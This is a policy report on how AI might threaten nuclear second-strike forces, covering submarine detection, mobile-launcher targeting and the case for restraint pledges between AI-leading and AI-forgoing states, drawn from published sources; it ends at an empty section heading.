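# Assurances that AI will not be used to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents

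## Second-strike forces and the fear of losing them

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Nine states can make that threat: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The threat is credible only if enough weapons, and the means of ordering their launch, would survive an enemy's first attack. It has been credible between the largest powers since about the late 1950s, mostly because submarines and mobile missiles are hard to find and because no defence can stop a large salvo of long-range missiles. Artificial intelligence could make the threat less credible by helping a state search satellite and sonar data for hidden weapons, break into the networks that carry launch orders, or build better interceptors.

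That doubt becomes a bargaining problem if states ever try to limit AI by agreement. Suppose one nuclear-armed state (the leading state) goes on developing frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, while another (the forgoing state) agrees not to. The forgoing state would want to know that the leading state won't use AI to undermine the nuclear forces that protect it. One possible answer is a restraint pledge, a promise not to develop, deploy or use AI-enabled means of destroying or disabling another state's nuclear deterrent. Whether states could word, verify and believe such a pledge depends on how nuclear forces survive an attack and how they might fail to.

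### Deterrence by retaliation

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that deterrence works by making an adversary think an attack would bring it too much harm or too little gain to be worthwhile. A nuclear-armed state can inflict more damage than almost any gain would justify, as long as it still has weapons to fire. Strategists therefore emphasize second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. This depends on survivability, the likelihood that enough of a nuclear force outlasts an attack to retaliate. Because survivability depends on more than the number of warheads, forty aboard a submarine that nobody can find may deter an adversary more than a thousand bombs on a few well-known airfields.

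A state with a secure second strike can hold out against much stronger rivals. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, drawing on the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, described such confrontations as contests of nerve rather than power, in which the side that cares more and will take more risk tends to prevail. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on issues Moscow considers vital. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but this has given them little leverage over it either.

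Military planners have long looked for a way around this. Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, rather than its cities. A disarming strike, also called a splendid first strike, is a counterforce attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate at an unacceptable level. The attacker need not then destroy any cities. As Pimpale (2026) explains in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a state without retaliatory weapons would have to surrender to the threat of the attacker's remaining weapons.

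Damage limitation is a more modest aim. It means destroying or intercepting enemy nuclear weapons to reduce the harm they could do in a war. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academics think it pointless and dangerous. Even if AI let the United States destroy 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons, the rest would still devastate the United States. US policy has long assumed instead that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that American threats are more credible if the enemy thinks the United States can limit its losses. The dispute matters for any pledge because a leading state could sincerely renounce a disarming strike and still pursue damage limitation, which would look to the other side much like preparation for such a strike.

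### How nine states protect their forces

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), an annual estimate for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, has the best public figures. It estimates that the world had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, and that Russia and the United States owned some 83 per cent of them. All the numbers below are estimates, and those for Israel and North Korea are especially rough.

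| State | Warheads in stockpile | Main forces |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 13 missile submarines; 324 long-range land-based missiles, some in silos and some on mobile launchers; about 60 bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 14 missile submarines; 400 missiles in silos; 65 nuclear-capable bombers |
| China | 620 | 6 missile submarines; 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles; 320 launchers in new silos; regional missiles; 20 bombers |
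| France | 290 | 4 missile submarines; about 50 aircraft with cruise missiles |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 4 missile submarines |
| India | 190 | 3 missile submarines; 88 land-based launchers; 48 aircraft |
| Pakistan | 170 | 126 land-based launchers; 36 aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | 50 land-based launchers; about 50 aircraft; possibly cruise missiles on submarines |
| North Korea | 60 | Land-based missiles of many ranges |

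A missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles. It can stay submerged for months, in water that blocks radar almost completely. The UK currently relies on SSBNs alone for its nuclear deterrent. One of its four boats is always on patrol with about 40 warheads aboard, so at a given moment the deterrent may depend on a single submarine. France also has four boats, with aircraft as a secondary nuclear force.

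Russia and China also have mobile launchers, vehicles that carry and fire nuclear missiles and survive by moving and hiding. The United States has none because, Winter-Levy said, Americans would not accept nuclear missiles being driven through their cities. Its land-based missiles sit in silos, which do not conceal them but are so strong that only a direct or nearly direct hit will destroy them.

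States with missiles in silos also rely on speed. Launch on warning means retaliating when sensors report incoming missiles, before they land. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Both countries have argued for decades that they need this readiness to avoid losing missiles on the ground. China seems to be moving towards launch on warning too. It long kept its warheads apart from its missiles, and it still stores most of the warheads. But the US Defense Department reports that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, and that its satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes.

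Smaller nuclear forces are less well protected. India may now occasionally send one submarine to sea with about 12 warheads. Pakistan stores all its warheads away from their launchers and is still testing its sea-based missile. North Korea has no submarine-launched missile in service. Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, may have put some on diesel-electric submarines. These states presumably depend a good deal on secrecy and on getting warheads out of storage in time.

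Some of these forces are also entangled with conventional ones. Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, sensors or communications, so that acting against one threatens the other. China, for example, has about 300 launchers for its DF-26 missile, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Only around a third of the launchers have a nuclear role, but an enemy hunting the conventional ones would threaten those too. This happened in war in May 2025, when India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that, according to outside assessments, have nuclear missions.

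States feared losing their second-strike forces before AI became a concern. Kristensen and Korda suggest that the most important reason all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals may be to keep a secure second strike as their rivals' weapons and defences improve.

### Three ways to undo a deterrent

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani and Winter-Levy listed three ways to take away a rival's second strike: destroy its weapons, disable the networks that would carry the order to use them, or intercept the missiles that survive.

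Destroying the weapons is mainly a problem of finding them. The attacker has to locate every submarine at sea and every mobile launcher in the field, then hit them all at nearly the same moment, along with the silos, before the defender launches on warning. A single missed submarine could retaliate with up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

An attacker could instead target nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and links used to decide on and order a launch. The American system comprises more than 150 smaller systems, including satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, ground radars, command posts and radio links. If an attack disabled them, an intact submarine might never receive an order to fire. To guard against this, British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding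 that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, and which may contain instructions to retaliate. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if its data indicated that the national leadership was gone. With such arrangements in place, cutting the links might only delay retaliation, but the delay could give an attacker more time to find and destroy submarines and launchers.

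Missile defence is dangerous when combined with a first strike, although it seems the least threatening of the three because it harms no weapons until they are in flight. Pimpale points out that the better a state's missile defence, the less thorough its first strike has to be. For example, a shield that can stop 50 missiles would be nearly worthless against a full salvo of 400, but if a first strike had already destroyed 350 of them, it could in principle stop the remaining 50. A state that fears for its deterrent will therefore count its rival's interceptors as part of the offence, whatever the rival calls them. It will also see little value in a promise that covers its submarines but omits its command network or the rival's shield.

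### What treaties have limited

Washington and Moscow have tried through treaties to protect each other's second strike, or at least to cap the forces that might threaten it. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles, until the United States withdrew in 2002. START I, signed in 1991 and in force from 1994 to 2009, cut each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, under the treaty's counting rules, and gave each side inspection rights. New START, in force from February 2011 until it expired on 5 February 2026, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not (NTD, *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*, 2026).

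Nothing has replaced New START. Russia had offered to keep observing its central limits informally, but the treaty lapsed without an American reply, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). The regular exchange of data on each side's forces also ended. Meanwhile, the United States is pursuing a large missile defence programme, Golden Dome, and in March 2026 France announced that it would enlarge its arsenal. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that the old treaty-based approach can be rebuilt among three nuclear "peers", but identifies more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons meet than in many other areas of either field.

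### Why a forgoing state would raise this first

A state that gives up frontier AI accepts that a rival may pull ahead in industry, intelligence and conventional arms. How bad that would be depends heavily on whether its nuclear deterrent still works. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider what would happen if the United States lost a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If deterrence holds, they argue, the country could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory. It would do worse in proxy wars and in places like the South China Sea, where a nuclear threat was never very credible, as the invasion of Ukraine showed. If deterrence fails, the winner would in effect be the only nuclear power left, and could demand tribute or annex whatever territory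 it wanted.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws nearly the same distinction. It calls the milder outcome "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, and the worse one a "strategic monopoly", in which a state controls its rivals' fate. A government might make some concessions on subnuclear dominance in return for money, access to AI services or a slower and safer pace of development, but it is hard to see what would compensate it for a rival's strategic monopoly.

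Forgoing AI could also make the damage harder to repair. Pimpale explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defence runs out of money first. If AI-run engineering cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the lagging state still pays $1 million per missile, every new missile leaves that state further behind. The prices are illustrative and the forecast is for the mid-2030s. Lalwani and Winter-Levy are much less pessimistic, noting that a state can do a lot to protect its missiles with netting, decoys and faster trucks. Even so, a state deciding whether to give up its own AI programme by agreement has reason to plan for the bad case.

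A state would notice a rival's new fleet of satellites or large network of ocean sensors, but it may not notice better software for analysing data the rival already collects. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that other states might not know such a breakthrough had happened. The fear of losing a second-strike force can do harm even when it is mistaken. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the impression that an adversary can find one's weapons may be enough to undermine deterrence, because each side then moves closer to hair-trigger alert and has to take ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

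A state that could disarm a rival might never do so. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did and never launched a preventive attack, partly, Winter-Levy suggested, because its leaders did not think the public would stand for one. That history offers some reassurance, though less to the state that could be disarmed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A state can also benefit from a disarming capability without using it, because it can threaten to win almost any war.

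Without some assurance, a worried state could build more warheads, adopt launch on warning, give local commanders authority to fire, build a new Dead Hand, or sabotage the rival's AI projects. Most of these options are dangerous. Pimpale also mentions a treaty but holds out little hope for it, because a leading state has no incentive to join a treaty that benefits only the laggard. This objection is strong against a free-standing promise, but weaker if the leading state makes the promise in exchange for the other side's agreement to stay out of frontier AI.

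## How AI could help find submarines

To be found at sea, a missile submarine must give off a signal that differs from its surroundings, and a sensor must be close enough to record it. A computer then has to separate the signal from the background noise. Next, a person or a computer has to decide whether the contact is a missile submarine, a different vessel or a whale, and track a submarine until a weapon arrives. AI can help most with these later steps, which are largely computation. It can help much less with the first two requirements, which depend on seawater and distance.

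### Signals and sensors

Seawater absorbs radar almost at once. Light travels farther in clear water, but very little remains after a few hundred metres. Low-frequency sound loses much less energy, and in the deep ocean it can bend back and forth between layers of water and travel for hundreds of miles. Navies therefore hunt submarines mainly by sound.

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It doesn't reveal the listener, but a single array of them gives only the direction of the noise and at best a rough distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and records the echo, so it works even against a silent submarine. But the submarine's crew can detect the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the echo, and can steer clear.

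The other methods look for physical disturbances. A magnetic anomaly detector measures how a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud. It can't penetrate the water, but its images may show the wake that a submerged submarine leaves on the surface. Lidar fires laser pulses into the sea and times the reflections.

Published detection ranges are short compared with the size of the ocean. Most of those below come from *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), a study by Tom Stefanick of the Brookings Institution, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985. The active sonar range and the laser depth come from Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026).

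| Method | What it measures | Published range or depth |
|---|---|---|
| Passive array on the seabed | Submarine noise | 5–63 km for a slow submarine, 50–90 km for a fast one |
| Passive array towed by a ship | Submarine noise | 1–6 km for a slow submarine, 3–49 km for a fast one |
| Low-frequency active sonar | Echoes from the hull | Roughly 50–100 km |
| Magnetic anomaly detector | Distortion of the Earth's magnetic field | About 1 km; 6 km claimed for quantum sensors |
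| Electric-field sensor | Voltages around the hull | Tens of metres |
| Satellite radar | Wakes on the surface | No reliable figure; best against fast, shallow submarines |
| Satellite lidar | Light reflected from the hull | 200 m deep, according to Pimpale |

The passive sonar figures are Chinese estimates of how well American equipment would detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250 km gap between Japanese islands. They vary widely because sea conditions vary. In the deep South China Sea, background noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Off Hainan, a small change of direction can cut the sound that gets through by a further 20 to 30 decibels, which means 100 to 1,000 times less energy. The long-term trend may also favour submarines. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) modelled warming oceans and found that acoustic detection ranges are shrinking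 in most areas.

Distance limits magnetic detection more severely, because the signal falls with the cube of distance, making it 216 times weaker at 6 km than at 1 km. Quantum magnetometers may be sensitive enough to detect the weaker signal, but Stefanick points out that such a sensor would be very easy to fool with a magnetic decoy. Horowitz (2026) reports in *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission, that Chinese researchers have tested a quantum magnetometer on a drone. He adds that tracking submarines this way would take a huge network of sensors, even in a confined area like the Taiwan Strait.

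### Radar and lasers in orbit

Satellites would make the biggest difference if they could detect submarines, because they could search the whole ocean without first knowing roughly where a submarine was. Pimpale considers them the most strategically significant option and thinks either the United States or China could have continuous radar coverage by 2030. Improving the detection of submarine wakes would then depend mostly on signal processing and ocean modelling, which AI could speed up.

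Submarines do leave wakes, and both superpowers put a lot of talent into detecting them by radar from the 1970s on. Stefanick quotes a 2017 simulation by two Chinese researchers, Peng Liu and Ya-Qiu Jin, in which the chance of detection "decreases dramatically" if the submarine is slow or deep, if the wind is high, or if the radar is far away relative to its own speed. Missile submarines on patrol deliberately go slow and deep. Stefanick found no evidence that a satellite radar could detect one reliably without also producing a great many false alarms.

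Pimpale accepts that wakes are easiest to detect when a submarine is near the surface, and infers that Russia and China are more exposed than the United States because their submarines patrol shallower seas. This is only partly right, because those seas range from less than 50 metres to several thousand metres deep, and parts of them are crowded with ships that leave their own wakes. An American submarine hunting there may also have to move faster than its target, so Chinese or Russian radar aircraft might detect it first. Pimpale's claim that a state could build the radar constellation looks sound, but there is no public evidence that the constellation would find a missile submarine on a normal patrol.

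Pimpale writes that lidar, which uses laser pulses, can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, and that China is developing a system that would reach 500 metres. Stefanick gives no maximum depth, but a rough calculation helps show how plausible these figures are. Clear open ocean removes about 3 per cent of the light per metre. At that rate, a pulse that goes down 200 metres and back keeps about five millionths of its energy, and less once scattering is counted. A pulse that goes down 500 metres and back keeps nearly 100 million times less than that. In murky coastal water that removes 10 per cent per metre, almost no light returns even from 200 metres. Lidar may therefore reach 200 metres in the clearest seas, but that figure is a poor guide to its range in the coastal waters where Chinese submarines patrol.

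A lidar satellite would also struggle to cover enough ocean. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7 km a second, and Stefanick estimates that it would need around 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 metres wide three times. At one joule per pulse, that takes a 2-kilowatt laser. If each pulse lights a spot as wide as the submarine, the satellite would have to spend more than five months above an area of a million square kilometres to cover it once. Clouds also block lidar, and they cover 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for good weather, though every patrol area would need good weather at the same time.

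### A hundred false contacts for one submarine

Any detector set to respond to fainter signals will miss fewer submarines but raise more false alarms. Submarines are so rare that even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose one submarine is hiding in a patrol area of 1,000,000 square kilometres, about twice the size of Spain, divided into 100,000 cells of 10 square kilometres each. If a detection system wrongly reports a submarine in 0.1 per cent of the empty cells, a single pass over the area yields about 100 false contacts. Even if the system never misses the real submarine, each contact has only about a 1 per cent chance of being it. An AI classifier that made a tenth as many false reports would still leave about ten false contacts.

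A second pass helps if it comes soon after the first. If the submarine can travel at up to 10 km an hour, then after one hour it must be within 10 km of its earlier position, an area of about 31 cells. If false contacts are random, a new one will appear in an area that small only about 3 per cent of the time, so all but about three of the original 100 can be ruled out. After six hours, the submarine could be in any of 1,131 cells, and about two-thirds of the original false contacts will have a new one close enough to look like the same vessel after it has moved. Each pass also adds about a hundred new false contacts to the list.

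Theorists have shown that if false alarms are dense enough, a tracking program can fail to follow its targets even with unlimited computing power. The density at which this happens depends on the sensors, the sea and the submarine's behaviour. AI can reduce the rate of false alarms, but it can't make up for a satellite that comes back too late or a signal that never reached the sensor.

### What AI could add

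AI could still improve submarine detection a lot. In Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024), Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, argued that navies have good sensors but lack a way to sort through more data, and messier data, than people can manage.

One promising technique is to combine data from several sensors before deciding whether anything is there. Normally each sensor reports only its own contacts, which discards any trace too faint to count by itself. A system that pools the raw recordings can detect when several faint traces line up along a plausible course. This gives more accurate tracks and fewer false ones, but it requires sending far more data, which is hard underwater.

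AI can also learn to recognise particular submarines by their sound if it has enough recordings of them. Stefanick found that the most successful systems combine neural networks with ocean physics and older signal processing, but still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) assessed quantum sensors, satellites, AI and advanced acoustics. He found an improvement only from applying AI to passive sonar, and called it "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

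Some Chinese researchers claim much more. In August 2025 they described an AI system that directs the whole hunt, using sources such as sonar buoys dropped by helicopters, and that could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent, the South China Morning Post reported. Kaushal and his colleague Edward Black objected that the system would need several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on the target's signature, according to Asia Times. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, in *The US Submarine Force Should Be Silent No More*, calls China's announcements of new submarine-hunting technology "probably more hype than hardware". Even a 95 per cent success rate with helicopters already nearby would be little evidence that the system could find a submarine somewhere in the Pacific.

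### Following a submarine with drones

An attacker who finds a submarine still has to track it. Passive sonar usually gives a hunter only the target's direction, so the hunter must manoeuvre and watch how that direction changes to work out the distance. It must be quiet and faster than the target to do this.

Underwater drones look attractive for finding submarines because they are much cheaper than submarines, and AI could steer them around reefs and fishing nets and coordinate their movements. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that swarms could eventually stalk missile submarines or form an ocean-wide net. Energy is one obstacle. A Chinese study of a large drone with an improved power source put its range at 2,780 km at 9.3 km an hour, or about 12 days, while a missile submarine can stay out for months.

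The drones would therefore have to work in relays, and nobody could know in advance where each handover would happen. Stefanick assumes two drones can signal each other across 10 km, which is optimistic if the drones must stay hidden. Covering 10 million square kilometres at that spacing would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair.

Drones have become larger since he wrote. By autumn 2025, according to Horowitz, China was testing two designs about 40 metres long in the South China Sea, with a claimed range of 18,500 km. If the claim is true, endurance is less of a problem than it was. But the figure of 100,000 depends on how far the drones can communicate covertly, and greater endurance doesn't increase that distance.

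### The Cold War precedent

The United States once tracked much of the Soviet missile submarine fleet. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so many of the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to get within reach of American targets. A network of seabed microphones called SOSUS gave their rough positions, and American aircraft and attack submarines then closed in. The Soviet submarines were noisy enough for American submarines to trail them unnoticed.

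By the 1980s, longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay near home. The US Navy responded with towed sonar arrays and taps on Soviet undersea cables, and kept finding the submarines. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". A secure submarine force can evidently become vulnerable even without AI.

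Most of the conditions that made this possible have gone, though. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 but 50 in 2022. Newer Russian submarines are nearly as quiet as American ones. A retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the navy couldn't be highly certain of finding even China's missile submarines once a crisis had begun. Submarines have become so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its old acoustic advantage over Russia or China.

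### Protected waters and decoys

American missile submarines hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russia and China instead keep theirs in "bastions", nearby seas that their aircraft, ships and shore-based defences can protect. Russia uses the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China probably uses the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea.

Stefanick calculates how long an American search of such a bastion would take, using assumptions that favour the hunter. Five missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres, each in its own zone, and the Americans know the zones. Ten attack submarines search without interference at 10 km an hour, detect everything within 10 km and never have a false alarm. If the missile submarines stay still, finding them all takes 63 days. If they move, they can slip into water that has already been searched, and the chance of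 having found a given submarine after *t* days becomes roughly 1 − e^(−*t*/63). That chance reaches 95 per cent after about 180 days, when the chance of having found all five is only 77 per cent. If AI doubled the detection range, these times would halve, but finding moving submarines would still take months.

The defender can also search for the attack submarines, and this is the core of Stefanick's case. An attack submarine that searches for months constantly risks passing a hidden sensor. If the defender's sensors are likely to detect it at three times the rate at which it is likely to find its target, the defender will detect the submarine first three times out of four. The defender can use active sonar freely, lay mines, and send a missile submarine past its own sensors to expose anything following it. Fixed sensors in familiar waters also continuously record the local background, which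 provides the data an AI system needs for training.

A loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine may be enough to serve as a decoy, since shallow water filters out many of the details that would distinguish it from a real submarine at a distance. Russia has presented a drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and has an advertised range of 1,400 km.

Longer-range missiles make bastions (protected waters) more useful. Brookes (2026), the head of US naval intelligence, testified that China's current missile submarines can reach parts of the United States from such waters. Their successors, due from the late 2020s, should be able to reach much more of it. The submarines are most vulnerable when leaving port, because satellites can detect them on the surface and a hunter waiting outside doesn't have to search for them. Chinese military academics worry about this. The risk is presumably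 worse for a country like the United Kingdom, which may have only one missile submarine at sea.

China is building up its own underwater surveillance. Its "Transparent Ocean" programme would link seabed arrays, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites through an AI system that Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain". Horowitz describes it as still in development and considers AI-enabled transparency of the oceans unlikely. Seif (2026), in *Preserving America's Undersea Advantage in the Indo-Pacific*, expects it to narrow the "stealth margin" of American submarines near chokepoints and other key areas rather than expose the whole ocean. Seif commands the US submarine force and was asking for money to protect it, so he had little reason to play down the threat. The submarines most at risk are the attack submarines that operate near China, not the missile submarines in the open Pacific.

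### Where the forecasts part

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for "the next 20 years and beyond", and Sanchez thinks a serious threat to them is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Others disagree. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warn in the subtitle of *Transparent Oceans?*, a study for the Australian National University, that the task of keeping submarines hidden "may be insuperable". David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, wrote in 2025 that the ocean is already becoming transparent to machines, and Asia Times reports that he expects it to be fully transparent by the mid-2030s. Pimpale gives the shortest timescale, two to four years, but that period starts only once AI can automate most of the design and deployment of new sensors.

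The disagreement is partly about what AI will be used for. Stefanick, writing in early 2025, treats it as a better way to process signals. Pimpale has in mind AI that does research and engineering, which might make exotic detection methods practical. One example is detecting the neutrinos from a submarine's reactor, which no hull can block. Physicists recently detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only 3 kg, whereas one well-known detector uses 50,000 tons of water. Finding a submarine this way remains speculative, but a forecast based on known sensors can't rule it out.

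The other difference matters more for a restraint pledge. Stefanick assumes that the United States and its allies will improve their sensors and data processing in parallel with Russia and China. That assumption would fail if only one side agreed to give up frontier AI. Pimpale similarly argues that an AI lead could be worth many years of ordinary progress and that the weaker side couldn't redesign its submarines in time. Pimpale expects a new submarine to take at least five to seven years even with very advanced AI, compared with a year or two for new satellites.

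A state that forgoes AI would still have a good deal of protection for its submarines, such as distance, cloud cover, slow speeds, mines and decoys that play recorded submarine sounds. An adversary would need far more sensors to overcome most of these, though better software alone might be enough to tell the decoys from the submarines.

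## How AI could help find mobile missile launchers

A mobile missile launcher is a very large truck, and unlike a submerged submarine it shows up on radar and in photographs. It is protected by staying deep inside its own country, driving among other traffic and soon leaving any place where it has been seen. To destroy one, an attacker has to record it with a sensor, recognise it as a launcher, link successive sightings into a track, and get its position to a weapon that lands before the launcher has gone far. AI can speed up recognition and tracking a good deal. Recording the launcher depends on satellites, drones and terrain, and hitting it in time depends mostly on how long a missile takes to fly there.

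### From radar echo to target

The main sensor is satellite radar, which has several modes. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the change their motion causes in the echo's frequency. It can follow many vehicles at once but loses any that park. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes from along the satellite's path into a detailed picture, but for a long time it couldn't image moving vehicles. Lieber and Press (2017), two American political scientists, report that engineers have since learned to process SAR data so that it reveals a moving vehicle's speed and direction. A civilian satellite can do this for anything truck-sized across a strip 150 km wide. Each mode still has limits, and the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) argues that analysts who overlook them have overrated the sensors.

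AI is best suited to recognizing launchers in data that has already been collected. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects more imagery and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest, and that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training the software. The launchers are also conspicuous. Glaser and Fetter (2016), who assessed whether the United States could destroy China's nuclear forces, describe the launcher of the DF-31A intercontinental missile as the largest vehicle on Chinese roads, and it travels with command and support vehicles. Software will still make mistakes. If one radar pass records 10,000 trucks and the software mistakes one in a thousand for a launcher, the attacker has ten false launchers to check. A camera satellite or a second radar can do this, but such checks are rarely possible for a faint sound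 in the ocean that might be a submarine.

A sighting of a mobile launcher is soon out of date. At 40 km an hour, a launcher covers 16 km in 24 minutes, and by then it may have passed several junctions and mixed with other trucks. Software can use a road map and the launcher's last known speed to narrow down where it could be. But if the launcher has driven into a tunnel and stayed there, the software has no new data on it until it comes out.

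Images that could reveal a launcher's position now reach analysts almost at once, according to Lieber and Press. Early in the Cold War, analysts waited at least a day for photographs from a U-2 spy plane, and satellite film could take weeks to arrive. AI can still remove the time people spend looking at the images.

### How many weapons a lost launcher costs

In most public models of such an attack, according to Winter-Levy, the attacker finds a launcher and then bombards the surrounding area with nuclear warheads. The standard estimate of how many it needs is

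N = (*vt*/*r*)²

where *v* is the launcher's speed, *t* is the time from the last sighting to impact, and *r* is the distance at which a weapon destroys a launcher. A launcher that can drive in any direction must be somewhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². Each weapon clears a circle of area π*r*², and N is the first area divided by the second. The table uses illustrative values of 40 km an hour for *v* and 4 km for *r*, and rounds up.

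| Time since last sighting | Distance driven | Weapons if it can go anywhere | Weapons if it must stay on one road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 7 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 25 | 5 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 100 | 10 |

The last column uses a version of the formula for a launcher that can only move forwards or back along a road. The launcher is somewhere on a stretch 2*vt* long, and each weapon covers about 2*r* of it, so the number of weapons needed is *vt*/*r*. This number grows in proportion to the delay rather than to its square.

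The standard formula's biggest omission is roads, and Glaser and Fetter think it is realistic to assume that China's launchers would stay on them. The DF-31A launcher almost certainly has to keep to paved roads, and its wide turning circle limits where it can change direction. They estimate that between a few and a dozen warheads would probably destroy a launcher spotted moving down a highway, or somewhat more if the road forks. The formula also omits terrain. Mountains can shield a launcher from blast, but they restrict where it can drive. For a large barrage, the formula gives too low a number because the circular areas that warheads destroy must overlap to leave no gaps. Covering the whole area takes about a fifth more weapons, plus spares for any that fail.

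The formula also assumes that nobody sees the launcher again after the weapon takes off. If a radar kept tracking the launcher and the warhead could steer toward its new position late in flight, *t* would shrink to the time since the last update, and one weapon might be enough. This would require unbroken radar coverage and a data link that survives the opening of a nuclear war.

Without such updates, the flight time limits what faster analysis can achieve. Suppose analysts take half an hour to find a launcher in an image and a land-based missile then takes another half hour to arrive. The launcher has 60 minutes to move, and an attack in open country would take 100 weapons. AI that cut the analysis to one minute would bring the number down to 27. Almost all of those would be needed because the launcher can move during the flight, which a submarine could shorten by firing from near the coast.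 Pimpale puts that flight time at under ten minutes. With one minute of analysis, the total delay would be at most 11 minutes, and four weapons would be enough.

These differences matter because warheads are limited. If all 132 of China's launchers for intercontinental missiles were in open country and had last been sighted 30 minutes earlier, a barrage against them would take 3,300 weapons, more than twice the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed. If the launchers were on roads, it would take about 530 to 1,580 weapons, at Glaser and Fetter's rate of four to twelve per launcher. The higher figure would use up all the warheads in a force of New START size, leaving none for China's new silos.

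### Launchers at home

An attacker needs far fewer weapons if the launchers haven't moved. Glaser and Fetter calculate that a launcher that stays put for 30 minutes after someone locates it is an easy target, so as few as 25 weapons, nuclear or long-range conventional, could destroy the 25 DF-31A launchers China had at the time. The open reports they reviewed indicate that China kept its launchers in garrison in peacetime, apart from training trips, and stored the warheads separately. In a crisis, special rail cars and escorted vehicles would have to bring the two together. The United States might notice those movements and strike the depots, the garrisons, or the bridges and tunnels between them.

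It is much easier for software to monitor known garrisons for unusual activity than to search a whole country. An attacker could use this monitoring to learn when launchers were about to leave and which ones to follow from the gate.

Glaser and Fetter write that Russia routinely keeps part of its mobile force in the field, while Pimpale writes that both Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison until a crisis. The difference matters a lot for an attack without warning, because the attacker would destroy launchers in garrison along with the silos and would not need to track them.

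A worried state can send its launchers out earlier or keep some out all the time, and Pimpale expects it to do so if it loses confidence in its submarines. But nuclear weapons on the road are more exposed to accidents and theft. Moving them during a crisis can also make the other side think war is coming, while waiting too long leaves them in garrison when an attack begins.

### North Korea, Iraq and China

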